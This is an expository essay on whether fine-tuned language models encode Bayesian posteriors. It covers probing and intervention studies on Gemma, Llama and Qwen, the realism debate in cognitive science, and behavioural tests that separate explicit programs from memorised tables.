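With Bayesian teaching, the models made the same recommendation as the program about 80 per cent of the time. The flight test used new flights but the same 624 users as the training conversations, so it isn't enough to show that the models learned a general method. The hotel and shopping tasks are more demanding. The hotel task has new features, such as distance from the centre, but the same kind of preference weights. The shopping task uses descriptions of real products, and its users want things like a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Bayesian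 teaching helped on both, though for Qwen its lead over oracle teaching on the shopping task was not statistically significant.

van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, their summary of this work for a general audience, suggest that language models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference". The gains on shopping support a weaker claim, that the models learned to pay attention to a user's earlier choices in a way that carries over to new products. Without a Bayesian program for shopping, no one can check whether they weigh those choices correctly.

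### Why a teacher that makes mistakes can teach more

Averaged over the five rounds, the program's recommendations were wrong about 40 per cent of the time, yet the models learned more from them than from the correct answers. The small example suggests why. At the start of round 2, the assistant knows only that the user chose A. Of the 12 users she might be, 9 want C and 3 want D. An oracle teacher therefore recommends C for nine of them and D for three, even though the conversation so far is the same for all 12. The Bayesian program recommends C every time because its answer depends only on what the assistant has seen, so a model can learn its rule from fewer examples.

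By the log-loss argument, a model with unlimited training on the oracle's answers would learn to give C a probability of 0.75. Qiu and colleagues always took the model's most probable answer, so this model would also recommend C, and the two kinds of teaching should lead to the same recommendations. But they report that fine-tuning on more conversations did not significantly improve the results. Either the extra data fell far short of what oracle teaching requires, or noisy answers are only part of the explanation.

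Two further experiments with Gemma rule out simpler explanations. One tested whether mistakes help by stopping a model from memorising its training data. The oracle teacher recommended a random wrong flight 40 per cent of the time, and accuracy after five rounds fell to 45 per cent. Unlike the Bayesian program's mistakes, which follow from the evidence, random mistakes make the teacher's answers harder to predict.

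The program might also have helped by passing on the correct prior, which was uniform because all 624 users were equally common. When Qiu and colleagues instead gave the program a prior based on Gemma's own assumptions about travellers, the model it taught reached 71 per cent, and with a prior based on the opposite assumptions, 66 per cent. Both models did worse than the one taught with the correct prior, but better than the one taught by the oracle.

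### Real users

Another 500 people played the user, stating their preferences for each feature and then choosing a flight in each of five rounds. With these users, the untrained models did well from the start but didn't improve over the rounds. Most people want cheap flights, so a model that assumes this is often right without learning anything about the person. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the simulated users to preferences that people had stated, untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 37 to about 60 per cent.

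On these human choices, the Bayesian-taught models did better than the program they were trained on. Qiu and colleagues see this as a sign that language models cope better with noise than symbolic programs do. But the program they tested had a likelihood that allows no mistakes, so one careless choice permanently rules out a user's true weights. People's choices matched their stated preferences only 60 per cent of the time, and about six in ten people contradicted those preferences at least twice in five rounds. The program's uniform prior also treated a preference for expensive flights as just as likely as a preference for cheap ones. A program with a finite β and a realistic prior would be a fairer comparison and easy to build. The result is therefore better evidence against this particular likelihood and prior than against explicit inference.

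### As Bayesian as their beliefs allow

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues look for something like the program's posterior inside the same trained models, mainly Gemma.

Bayesian-taught Gemma agreed with the program's final recommendation in 84 per cent of cases and oracle-taught Gemma in 69 per cent. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model, although many of the language models in the martingale tests were sensitive to order. When Bayesian-taught Gemma disagreed with the program, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to the program's second choice and 17 per cent to its last. Oracle-taught Gemma gave them 48 and 26 per cent when it disagreed, so its errors depended less on how good the flights were.

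To measure the model's beliefs, the researchers fitted probes that use its activations to estimate a probability for each of the five possible weights of each feature. They then computed the KL divergence of these probabilities from the program's posterior after four rounds. A uniform guess over the five weights gives a divergence of about 0.62 for three of the features and 0.77 for the number of stops. The probes averaged 0.25 on Bayesian-taught Gemma and 0.40 on oracle-taught Gemma, but did little better than the uniform guess on untrained Gemma.

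The researchers then tested how well the explicit program would do with these beliefs in place of its own. They averaged the weights the probes read, applied the program's rule for choosing a flight, and compared the result with the model's own recommendation.

| Model and teaching | Agreement with the program, using the decoded beliefs | Gain over the model's own recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Bayesian | 0.86 | 0.02 |
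| Gemma, oracle | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Llama, Bayesian | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Llama, oracle | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Qwen, Bayesian | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, oracle | 0.74 | 0.06 |

The title refers to the first row. Bayesian-taught Gemma recommends flights almost as well as an exact decision rule would using only Gemma's decoded beliefs. The remaining gap between it and the explicit Bayesian program would then come mostly from its beliefs, not from how it uses them. Oracle-taught Gemma encodes more information about the user than its recommendations reflect. The title doesn't mean that the Bayesian-taught model performs full Bayesian inference, and Tsvilodub and colleagues say explicitly that it is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

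The model and the decision rule could match the program about equally often without agreeing case by case. If one matches it on 86 of 100 occasions and the other on 84, they might both match it on as few as 70. The error in a decoded belief also didn't predict how far the model's probabilities for the three flights were from the program's. One would expect it to if the model's recommendations came from those beliefs. The researchers reply that the beliefs may still matter, because the model can also go wrong when the flights are almost equally good.

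Their more direct test replaces the belief inside the network. They averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the program was most confident about some preference, such as a liking for long flights, and blended this average into other conversations. The model should then change its recommendation where the program would, and keep it otherwise. The score averages the success rates for these two cases, so a model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5. Bayesian-taught Gemma scored 0.77 and oracle-taught Gemma 0.52. Giving the oracle-taught model the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs raised its score only to 0.61, so the two models differ both in what they encode about the user and in how they use it.

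Even Bayesian-taught Gemma doesn't seem to work through the rounds as the program does. A Bayesian can update after every choice or multiply all the likelihoods at the end, with the same result. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked parts of the network's attention so that it could use only one of these methods. Agreement with the program fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when the model could only combine the rounds at the end, and to 0.56 when it had to pass a belief from each round to the next. The network seems closer to combining the rounds at the end, but the drop in both cases means that neither method describes it well.

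Qwen's results don't match the claim in the paper's title. Qwen left as much information unused after Bayesian teaching as after oracle teaching, and replacing its beliefs had almost no effect on its recommendations.

### Probabilities written in text

Qiu and colleagues also measured the model's beliefs by asking about them. After each round, the user asked, for example, how strongly she prefers cheap flights on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each answer. When they couldn't read a model's probabilities, as with Gemini, they asked it to write a percentage beside each answer. They then applied the program's decision rule to these stated beliefs.

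| Model | Accuracy of its own recommendations | Accuracy of the rule applied to its stated beliefs | How often the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 37% | 48% | 46% |
| Gemma, Bayesian teaching | 76% | 72% | 81% |
| Llama, untrained | 38% | 47% | 32% |
| Llama, Bayesian teaching | 75% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen, untrained | 37% | 34% | 21% |
| Qwen, Bayesian teaching | 68% | 36% | 35% |
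| Gemini 1.5 Pro, untrained | 51% | 57% | 53% |

Bayesian teaching nearly doubled the accuracy of Qwen's recommendations, but Qwen's stated beliefs remained close to useless, so a user who asked what it had learned about her would get an answer unrelated to its recommendations. The reverse can happen too. When the researchers trained Gemma to state the program's best estimate of the weights, but not to recommend flights, applying the rule to its stated beliefs gave the right answer 79 per cent of the time, while its own recommendations were right only 55 per cent of the time. Training Gemma on both tasks brought these figures to 79 and 78 per cent respectively.

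A written probability therefore doesn't make a model's inference explicit. A model that writes "70 per cent" may have produced the number in the same way as any other word, and may not use it afterwards. Untrained Gemma didn't use its stated distribution even when Qiu and colleagues put it back into the prompt. Its recommendations were right 38 per cent of the time, about the same as before. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* reports a similar result in a task where language models choose what to show a learner. A Bayes-optimal teacher best described most models' choices, but prompting the models to infer what the learner was missing didn't reliably improve their later choices.

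If changing the 70 to 30 changes the recommendation accordingly, the number in the text works like the posterior variable in the two-train program. The model is then a mixed case, because a reader can correct the number but may not be able to correct the prior behind it. Gemini's stated beliefs favoured cheap, short and early flights before it had seen any choices, although nobody had written that prior down. For the inference to be explicit, the text would also have to contain the rest of the calculation, as the answers of Filbry and colleagues' reasoning models do.

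### Keeping the posterior outside the network

A designer can avoid relying on what a model does with its own numbers by giving a program the job of updating them. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built such a system for the flight-booking game on which Qiu and colleagues based theirs. Its users describe the flight they want in words, and there are eight features instead of four. If someone asks for "the JetBlue flight" and that flight happens to be expensive, the choice alone suggests a taste for expensive flights, while the words suggest that the airline mattered. The likelihood covers both kinds of evidence:

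p(words | weights) = α × p(words | she wants to identify her best flight) + (1 − α) × p(words | she wants to describe her weights).

Two networks built on BERT, an early language model, supply these probabilities, and a program samples the posterior over weights. On new sets of flights, the system was right 59.1 per cent of the time with α = 0.5, compared with 52.8 per cent when it used only the flight that the words referred to and 57.8 per cent when it used only the description. These figures aren't comparable with Qiu and colleagues' 81 per cent, because the users' remarks here were vague and there were twice as many features to learn.

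Many of the errors began in the language network, which identified the right flight only 74 per cent of the time. When Lin and colleagues skipped the updates where the network picked the wrong flight, the full system's lead over the description-only version after six remarks grew by 4 percentage points. The program applies Bayes' rule correctly to whatever it receives, so a misread sentence raises the probability it assigns to the wrong weights.

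*QuickLAP* (2025) addresses this problem for robots that people correct by hand while commenting on what they want. A language model estimates which features the comment concerns, how the preference should change and how confident that interpretation is. A formula then combines these estimates with the physical correction, giving less influence to less confident interpretations. Suppose the correction suggests a weight of −0.2 for some feature and the comment suggests −0.8. If both estimates have a variance of 0.1, a Gaussian update from a flat prior gives −0.5. If the comment is vague and its estimate has a variance of 0.9, the result is −0.26. The method therefore depends on the language model assigning low confidence when its interpretation might be wrong.

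All these systems need a list of features in advance. *HyperTrace* (2026) replaces the list with hypotheses in ordinary language, such as "prefers concise implementation details". A language model proposes several hypotheses and scores the available replies under each one. A program then raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the user's choice and drops those with little support. The program can't raise the weight of a preference that the language model never proposes, which is the same problem as the travel agent with no concept of step-free access. *HyperTrace* therefore keeps adding new kinds of preference so that the set doesn't narrow too early. It also has to recognise messages that give no evidence about what the user wants, such as greetings and typing errors.

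Two related systems infer hidden rules instead of preferences, and they define the prior differently. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), each hypothesis is a sentence paired with a short Python program. The prior is a formula that favours short sentences, the likelihood comes from running the code, and the language model only suggests and revises hypotheses. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), the prior is the language model's distribution over programs before it receives any data. A researcher can sample from that prior but can't read or edit it directly. Different programs can also do the same thing, so the system has to add up their weights to measure its uncertainty about the rule.

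On the flight task, the program is now only slightly more accurate. Gemma reaches 78 per cent by itself after training on both the program's recommendations and its estimates, compared with 81 for the program. The two differ more in the computation they need. Fine-tuning a model took about an hour on four graphics processors, and each recommendation then requires only running the model as usual. The exact program is easy to run with four features, but with eight it would have to track 390,624 possible users, and nobody can list the possible users of an online shop. *HyperTrace* can handle open-ended preferences, but it has to score every reply under every hypothesis, so ten hypotheses and three replies require 30 scores for each choice the user makes. To reduce this computation, it shortens long replies and sends easier steps to different models.

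The designs also differ in how hard it is to correct a mistake. A wrong prior is easy to replace in the flight program, but replacing one in Gemma would require retraining it on new conversations. In *HyperTrace*, a person could delete a mistaken hypothesis about the user, but a faulty likelihood score would be harder to find because a language model produces it.

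## If two systems behave alike, how can one tell which holds a posterior?

After Bayesian teaching, Gemma recommended the same flight as the explicit program about 80 per cent of the time. The program works from a list of 624 probabilities, but this agreement doesn't show whether Gemma uses anything similar. Psychologists have the same problem with people, who often combine uncertain evidence almost as well as a Bayesian would. Their debate about what this behaviour implies about the mind has produced several tests that also apply to programs and networks.

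### Realists and instrumentalists

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system does and why, the algorithmic level covers its representations and steps, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. In the two-train example, "forecast the next choice using the posterior predictive" is a computational-level description. It fits the short program, the tally-keeping network and the memorised table equally well, because they differ only at the lower levels.

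In *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), Rescorla defends *realism* about successful Bayesian models of perception and movement. On this view, people really have priors, which combine with sensory input to cause a posterior, and the posterior causes what they perceive or do. *Instrumentalists* regard such a model only as a useful tool for predicting outputs from inputs, and conclude only that the mind works as if it performed Bayesian inference.

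A realist can hold that the brain encodes a posterior without claiming that it contains a list of probabilities. In one proposed scheme, each neuron in a group has a preferred value. The mean of the encoded distribution is the average of these values, weighted by how many times each neuron fires, and the variance is inversely proportional to the total number of spikes. If neurons that prefer speeds of 1, 2 and 3 fire 2, 6 and 2 times, the mean is 2. If each fires twice as many times, the mean is still 2, but the variance is half as large. This activity encodes a posterior, provided that behaviour depends on it.

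Rescorla argues for realism the way many philosophers argue that subatomic particles exist. If a theory explains a lot, that is a reason to think it is approximately true. One of his examples is a model of why people tend to overshoot a remembered target when they navigate towards it. According to the model, their prior favours slow speeds, so they underestimate how far they have travelled. The model also explains why they overshoot more when the visual signs of movement are poor, and why they stop short of distant targets.

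The philosopher Ned Block objects that evolution could produce Bayesian behaviour without any representation of probability. He cites an experiment on pea plants whose roots were divided between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, constant in one pot and variable in the other. When the average was high, the plants grew more roots in the constant pot, and when it was low, they grew more in the variable one.

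This pattern makes sense if a plant needs a minimum amount to survive, say 5 units. If both pots average 8, a constant pot always provides enough, while one that varies between 2 and 14 often doesn't. If both average 3, the constant pot never provides enough, but one that varies between 0 and 6 sometimes does. The plants act as if they were weighing averages and risks, although they have no nervous system.

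Rescorla agrees that the plants have no beliefs, but he denies that the cases are alike. A machine can respond to how often a coin lands heads without having a degree of belief about it. Nobody has proposed a prior or a likelihood for the pea plants, let alone shown that a Bayesian model predicts their growth in detail. He accepts that a look-up table could simulate Bayesian inference, but thinks this possibility should be taken seriously only once someone develops it into a model that explains as much as the Bayesian model does.

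Williams and Drayson argue in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science* that this debate often conflates the distinction between black-box and mechanistic models with the distinction between realism and instrumentalism. A black-box model describes only how outputs depend on inputs, while a mechanistic model describes what happens in between. One can be a realist or an instrumentalist about either kind. For example, a realist about a black-box model might claim that a network's forecasts really do follow the posterior predictive, without claiming anything about its activations. An instrumentalist about a mechanistic model might describe the network as keeping a "tally" because this helps predict the effect of an edit, without believing that the tally is a distinct part of the network.

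### Are Bayesian models too flexible?

In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that Bayesian models that stay at the computational level have too few constraints, because the modellers ignore evidence about how the mind works and seldom measure the environment that their priors are supposed to describe. They wanted modellers to say which parts of a model are claims about psychology and to combine them with theories of mechanism.

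In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis argue that modellers can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the utilities in so many ways that Bayesian models become unfalsifiable, and that these models rarely predict data better than simpler alternatives.

The two-train example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose that someone's forecast is 0.70 after one cheap choice. A prior of 0.30 for "price" with β = 2 fits this exactly, but so does an even prior with β = 1.49. One model attributes the low forecast to a belief about travellers in general, and the other attributes it to a belief about how often they make mistakes. More forecasts can separate them:

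| Choices so far | Prior of 0.30, β = 2 | Even prior, β = 1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| cheap | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| cheap, cheap | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that Bowers and Davis misdescribe how researchers use these models and don't test the approach against specific alternatives. Griffiths and colleagues argue that an optimal solution allows a "teleological explanation", which explains behaviour by the problem it solves. Bowers and Davis answer that, in practice, researchers treat a successful model as evidence for the optimality they had to assume to build it.

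This kind of explanation has a firmer basis for trained networks because training rewards Bayesian forecasts, but the explanation can't distinguish the tally from the memorised table.

Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, accept that Bayesian modelling can describe almost any data after the fact. They suggest a *comparison test*, in which researchers estimate a person's prior over the same states of the world from two different experiments. If the estimates disagree, this casts doubt on whether one consistent prior controls the person's behaviour. An inaccurate prior doesn't cast the same doubt, because someone can apply Bayes' rule correctly to a mistaken belief.

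### What choices reveal about beliefs

One can also infer someone's probabilities from their choices. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is exactly one probability distribution that, together with a suitable utility for each outcome, always gives the preferred option the higher expected utility. This is called a *representation theorem*. One of the axioms is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Another requires people to ignore any outcomes that two options share when choosing between them.

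Suppose an agent books tickets for the traveller. The cheap train is worth 1 to her if she values price and 0 if she values speed, and a mid-priced train is worth m either way. If the agent books the cheap train whenever m is below 0.881 and the mid-priced one whenever m is higher, we can represent the agent as assigning a probability of 0.881 to her valuing price.

Zynda (2000) points out in *Representation theorems and realism about degrees of belief* that being representable in this way isn't the same as having the probability. Unless one assumes in advance that the agent maximises expected utility, the same preferences are also consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Elliott's draft *Realism and representations in decision theory* gives the example of replacing each probability p with 9p + 1. The agent then stores 8.93 for "price" and 2.07 for "speed", and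 it makes exactly the same bookings if it subtracts 1 from each number before weighing the outcomes. The two numbers add up to 11, but the agent stores 10 for anything certain, so dividing them by 10 doesn't turn them into probabilities.

This recoding matters little to someone looking for an encoded posterior, because a probe can undo it. A larger gap in the argument is that the theorem doesn't require the agent to store any number for "price". A table that lists the right booking for every value of m would also satisfy the theorem. De Finetti's theorem about forecasts doesn't specify the mechanism either.

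The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accept that Savage's probabilities and utilities may differ from the agent's actual beliefs and desires, but add that inference to the best explanation seems to favour treating them as the real ones. This argument resembles Rescorla's, and its strength depends on how many different choices the representation explains. Savage's axioms cover preferences among every possible way of assigning outcomes to states, and his original theorem requires infinitely many states, so an experimenter can check only a few of these preferences.

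The axioms also concern preferences at a single time. An agent could satisfy them both before and after seeing a cheap choice, yet raise its probability for "price" from 0.5 to only 0.6, when Bayes' rule requires 0.881. So choices that satisfy the axioms at one time don't show that the agent updates by Bayes' rule.

### The transfer criterion

Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that near-optimal performance is necessary for a Bayesian account but only weak evidence for it. They describe a process that combines perceptual cues almost optimally but bears little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory. They therefore propose *transfer criteria*. If a person stores the prior, the likelihood and the costs separately, and one of them changes, the person should be able to combine the new one with the other two immediately, without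 relearning the task.

Suppose that the travellers now come from a city where only one in ten values price. A system with a separate prior can learn this from first trips alone, because the share of travellers who take the cheap train first falls from 50 per cent to about 20. When one of them does take the cheap train, the posterior for "price" is

(0.1 × 0.881) / (0.1 × 0.881 + 0.9 × 0.119) = 0.451,

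and the forecast for her second trip is

0.451 × 0.881 + 0.549 × 0.119 = 0.46.

The system can make this forecast before it observes any second trips by travellers from the new city. A fixed mapping from choices to forecasts stays at 0.79. A system that relearns the mapping by trial and error will also reach 0.46, but only after observing second trips. Of 1,000 travellers from the new city, about 195 take the cheap train first, and about 90 of those take it again. The test therefore depends on the first forecasts after the change.

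Maloney and Zhang review an experiment of this kind by Trommershäuser and colleagues, in which the penalty changed. People had 700 milliseconds to touch a green circle on a screen, with a red circle partly overlapping it. During several hundred practice trials, touching the red circle carried no penalty. When the researchers introduced one, the best place to aim depended on the size of the penalty, the position of the circles and how widely the person's touches scattered. People aimed close to the best point, with no sign of gradual improvement over the first trials with the penalty. They had apparently learned their own scatter during practice and could combine it with new penalties.

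In a similar experiment by Hudson and colleagues, people had to time their movements to avoid a penalty. A simulated learner that adjusted its timing after each mistake ended up with about the right average, but in 17 of 20 cases its timing became more variable than it had been in training. People's timing did not become more variable, which is evidence that they weren't learning by trial and error.

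People fail some tests of this kind. They made systematic errors when there were two penalty regions of different severity. When they had to touch two targets in sequence, they spent slightly longer on the first even when the second was worth five times as much.

Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) changed the likelihood instead in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*. Participants had to find a hidden octopus on a screen, using a cloud of eight dots centred on its true position. White and black octopuses tended to hide in different places, and one colour's hiding places were more spread out than the other's. After three blocks of trials, the researchers introduced a wider, less reliable cloud of dots.

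A Bayesian would immediately trust the wider cloud less. The weight on the dots should fall from 0.47 for the medium cloud to 0.18 for the wide one with the narrow prior, and from 0.85 to 0.58 with the wide prior. In the first experiment, participants didn't give the wide cloud significantly less weight than the medium one. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that the two priors had different spreads. These participants did give the wide cloud less weight, though still much more than the optimum.

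The first experiment does not show that people were using a look-up table. Participants also gave the dots too much weight in a third experiment, which included all the clouds from the start, so they may not have learned the priors well. An earlier experiment by Sato and Körding, with a simpler task, did find transfer. *Are we really Bayesian?* (2024) notes that people can give more weight to more reliable information, as Bayes' rule requires, and still fall short of the optimum.

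Rescorla uses such adjustments in an *argument from altered priors*. When people in a virtual environment estimate how far they have travelled, their estimates shift towards the average of the distances they have recently experienced. After a few practice trials they get no feedback, so rewards can't be driving the change. A realist can explain it as a change in the prior. An instrumentalist can describe the new behaviour but, Rescorla argues, has no principled reason to expect it. Block replies that whatever simulates the effect of a prior might also simulate the effect of changing it. Rescorla answers that Block needs to offer a specific alternative, not just suggest that one is possible.

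A neural network can learn from its training data to adjust its forecasts when the prior changes. Suppose we train a network on travellers from thousands of cities, each with a different share who value price. Minimising log loss favours using everything the network has seen in a city, including other people's first trips. In the new city, it can then forecast about 0.46 after one cheap choice with no change to its weights. It might keep a running estimate of the share who value price, which would be an encoded prior, but we can't establish that from its forecast. The argument from altered priors is therefore weaker when the training data already contained changes of the same kind. Psychologists rarely know everything a person has learned from, but researchers who train a network can leave one kind of change out of the training data and then test the network on it.

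### Seven tests on three systems

The table lists seven tests of the explicit program, a network with an encoded tally, and a memorised table that imitates the program. Each system forecasts the traveller's next choice and books her a ticket. As before, if she values price, the cheap train is worth 1 to her and the fast train 0. If she values speed, the cheap train is worth 0 and the fast train 1. A mid-priced train is worth 0.6 either way. Her record is one cheap choice unless the table lists another.

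| Test | Explicit program | Network with an encoded posterior | Memorised table |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prior: 0.1 for "price" | Forecast falls from 0.79 to 0.46 | The same, if the new prior can reach the tally | Stays at 0.79 |
| New costs: the cheap train is worth −5 if she values speed | Switches to the mid-priced train | The same, if it takes costs as an input | Still books the cheap train |
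| True hypothesis outside the set: 7 cheap choices in 10, from someone who takes the cheap train 70 per cent of the time | Forecasts 0.88 | About 0.88, if training covered such records | 0.88 |
| Reordered data: two cheap choices and a fast one, in any order | 0.79 each time | 0.79 each time | 0.79 each time |
| Self-generated data: one further choice | Average forecast stays at 0.79 | Stays at 0.79 | Stays at 0.79 |
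| Edited internal state: reset to even odds | Forecast falls to 0.50, then rises to 0.79 after another cheap choice | The same, if the edit reaches the right activations | Only the edited entry changes; the next forecast is 0.87 |
| Offer to reveal what she values, for a price | Pays up to 0.119 | The same, if it can evaluate offers | Has no entry for the offer |

The memorised table passes three of these tests perfectly: outside hypothesis, reordered data and self-generated data. These tests can detect an inexact imitation but not an exact one.

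**New prior.** Lowering the prior from 0.5 to 0.1 divides the odds for "price" by nine, whatever the traveller has done. In the network, this means subtracting 1.10 from the tally. The network can do this unaided only if it has learned to use an input that describes the population. Otherwise its prior is fixed in its weights, and the network will stay at 0.79 even though it encodes a posterior. The test therefore checks whether the prior can be adjusted separately, which having a posterior does not require.

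A system could also pass by following a crude rule, such as lowering every forecast when it learns that few people value price. Checking the exact forecasts would expose such a rule. With the new prior, the forecasts after zero, one and two cheap choices should be 0.195, 0.463 and 0.773. These are drops of 0.305, 0.327 and 0.094, so no fixed reduction fits them all.

**New costs.** At a posterior of 0.881, the expected value of the cheap train falls to 0.881 − 5 × 0.119 = 0.29, which is less than 0.6. After two cheap choices, the expected value would be 0.89, and the program would book the cheap train again. An agent that learns from rewards will eventually find the new bookings, so again only the first bookings count. An agent without a posterior can also pass the test by requiring a higher forecast before it books the cheap train. In this example the forecast and the posterior always rise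 together, so a rule about one can replace a rule about the other. A better test would use two histories that lead to the same forecast but different beliefs.

**A true hypothesis outside the set.** The program can consider only travellers who take the cheap train 88 or 12 per cent of the time. After seeing a traveller take it seven times in ten, the program is almost certain that the rate is 88 per cent and forecasts 0.88. Someone who counts frequencies would correctly forecast 0.70. The program's mistake is evidence for a posterior over two types, but a rule that forecasts 0.88 for whichever train is well ahead would make the same mistake. A Bayesian with a broader prior wouldn't make it, and a network trained on enough different tasks might not either, since such networks can act on a broader prior than their training tasks alone would give them.

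**Reordered and self-generated data.** The program passes both tests because its forecast depends only on the tally and it treats its own simulated choices as draws from the posterior predictive. A program that always forecasts 0.79 also passes, although it ignores the evidence, as would a Bayesian who is already certain how often everyone takes the cheap train. Failing is also hard to interpret, because a Bayesian who thinks tastes change over time should take order into account.

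One test is to **edit the internal state**. Setting the program's posterior to 0.5 changes everything calculated from it, including later forecasts, bookings and offers, whereas changing one entry in the memorised table leaves the others as they were. In a network, as with the edits to the Mess3 transformer, an edit can fail to change a belief that a probe reads accurately, or it can change only a stored forecast.

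One test is to see how much expected value the program will give up to learn the traveller's preferences. With a posterior of 0.881, booking the cheap train has an expected value of 0.881. If the program knew her preferences, it could always book a train worth 1 to her, so the information is worth 0.119. Before she has made any choices, the best booking is the mid-priced train, so the information is worth 0.4. After two cheap choices, it is worth only 0.018. An agent could imitate this pattern with a rule to ask questions early and stop later. But after one cheap choice and one fast one, the odds are even again, so an agent that holds a posterior should again be willing to give up as much as 0.4 for the information.

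Maloney and Zhang describe a version of this test that Battaglia and Schrater ran with people. Dots appeared one at a time around an invisible target, and people had limited time to touch it. Waiting for more dots gave them better information but left less time for an accurate movement. People divided their time almost optimally, and they waited longer when the dots were more scattered. This suggests that they took account of their uncertainty, though a simple rule to wait longer for more scattered dots would produce part of this pattern.

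Combining the tests makes imitation harder, because the same posterior has to account for several kinds of behaviour. After one cheap choice, a posterior of 0.881 implies a forecast of 0.79, a booking on the cheap train and a price of 0.119 for information. If the prior changes to 0.1, the posterior becomes 0.451, so the forecast should fall to 0.46, the booking should switch to the mid-priced train and the price for information should rise to 0.4. If a system passes the forecast test through a special rule, there is no reason to expect it to get the price right as well.

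### What behaviour can't settle

A large enough table can still pass any finite set of behavioural tests fixed in advance, since whoever fills it can copy in the answers. Such tests therefore cannot distinguish the table from the program. The table of forecasts for up to ten choices has 2,047 entries, and it needs 184,230 to cover bookings under nine priors and ten sets of costs. The program only has to accept the prior and the costs as inputs.

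Testers can respond by choosing cases at random from a set much larger than the table could hold. A table that covers 90 per cent of the possible tests has a 12 per cent chance of passing 20 random ones and a 0.5 per cent chance of passing 50. For the same reason, a very small network that correctly answers a huge variety of questions can't have stored each answer separately.

This rules out a large table but not every compact method that works without a posterior. In the two-train example, a system could calculate its forecast directly from the prior and the number of choices of each kind, without computing the posterior as a separate quantity. It would pass every behavioural test on the forecasts. An instrumentalist could say that there is nothing more of interest to discover about such a system. A realist would want to know whether the system computes anything that works as a posterior,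 so that changing it would affect forecasts, bookings and offers together. No list of outputs can answer that question, but examining the inside of a program or network can, at least in principle.

Behavioural tests can also reject a system that does hold a posterior. Suppose an explicit program draws ten samples of the traveller's type from its posterior and uses their proportions in place of the exact probabilities. After one cheap choice, there is a 28 per cent chance that all ten samples will be "price". In that case, the program forecasts 0.88 instead of 0.79 and offers nothing for information about what she values. If it keeps those samples and only reweights them after each new choice, it can never again give "speed" any probability, however many fast trains she takes.

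This program's code contains a prior, a likelihood and an approximate posterior that anyone can inspect, although from the outside it looks like a rigid imitator. Drawing more samples would fix this. With 1,000 samples, its forecast after one cheap choice would usually be within 0.02 of the correct value.
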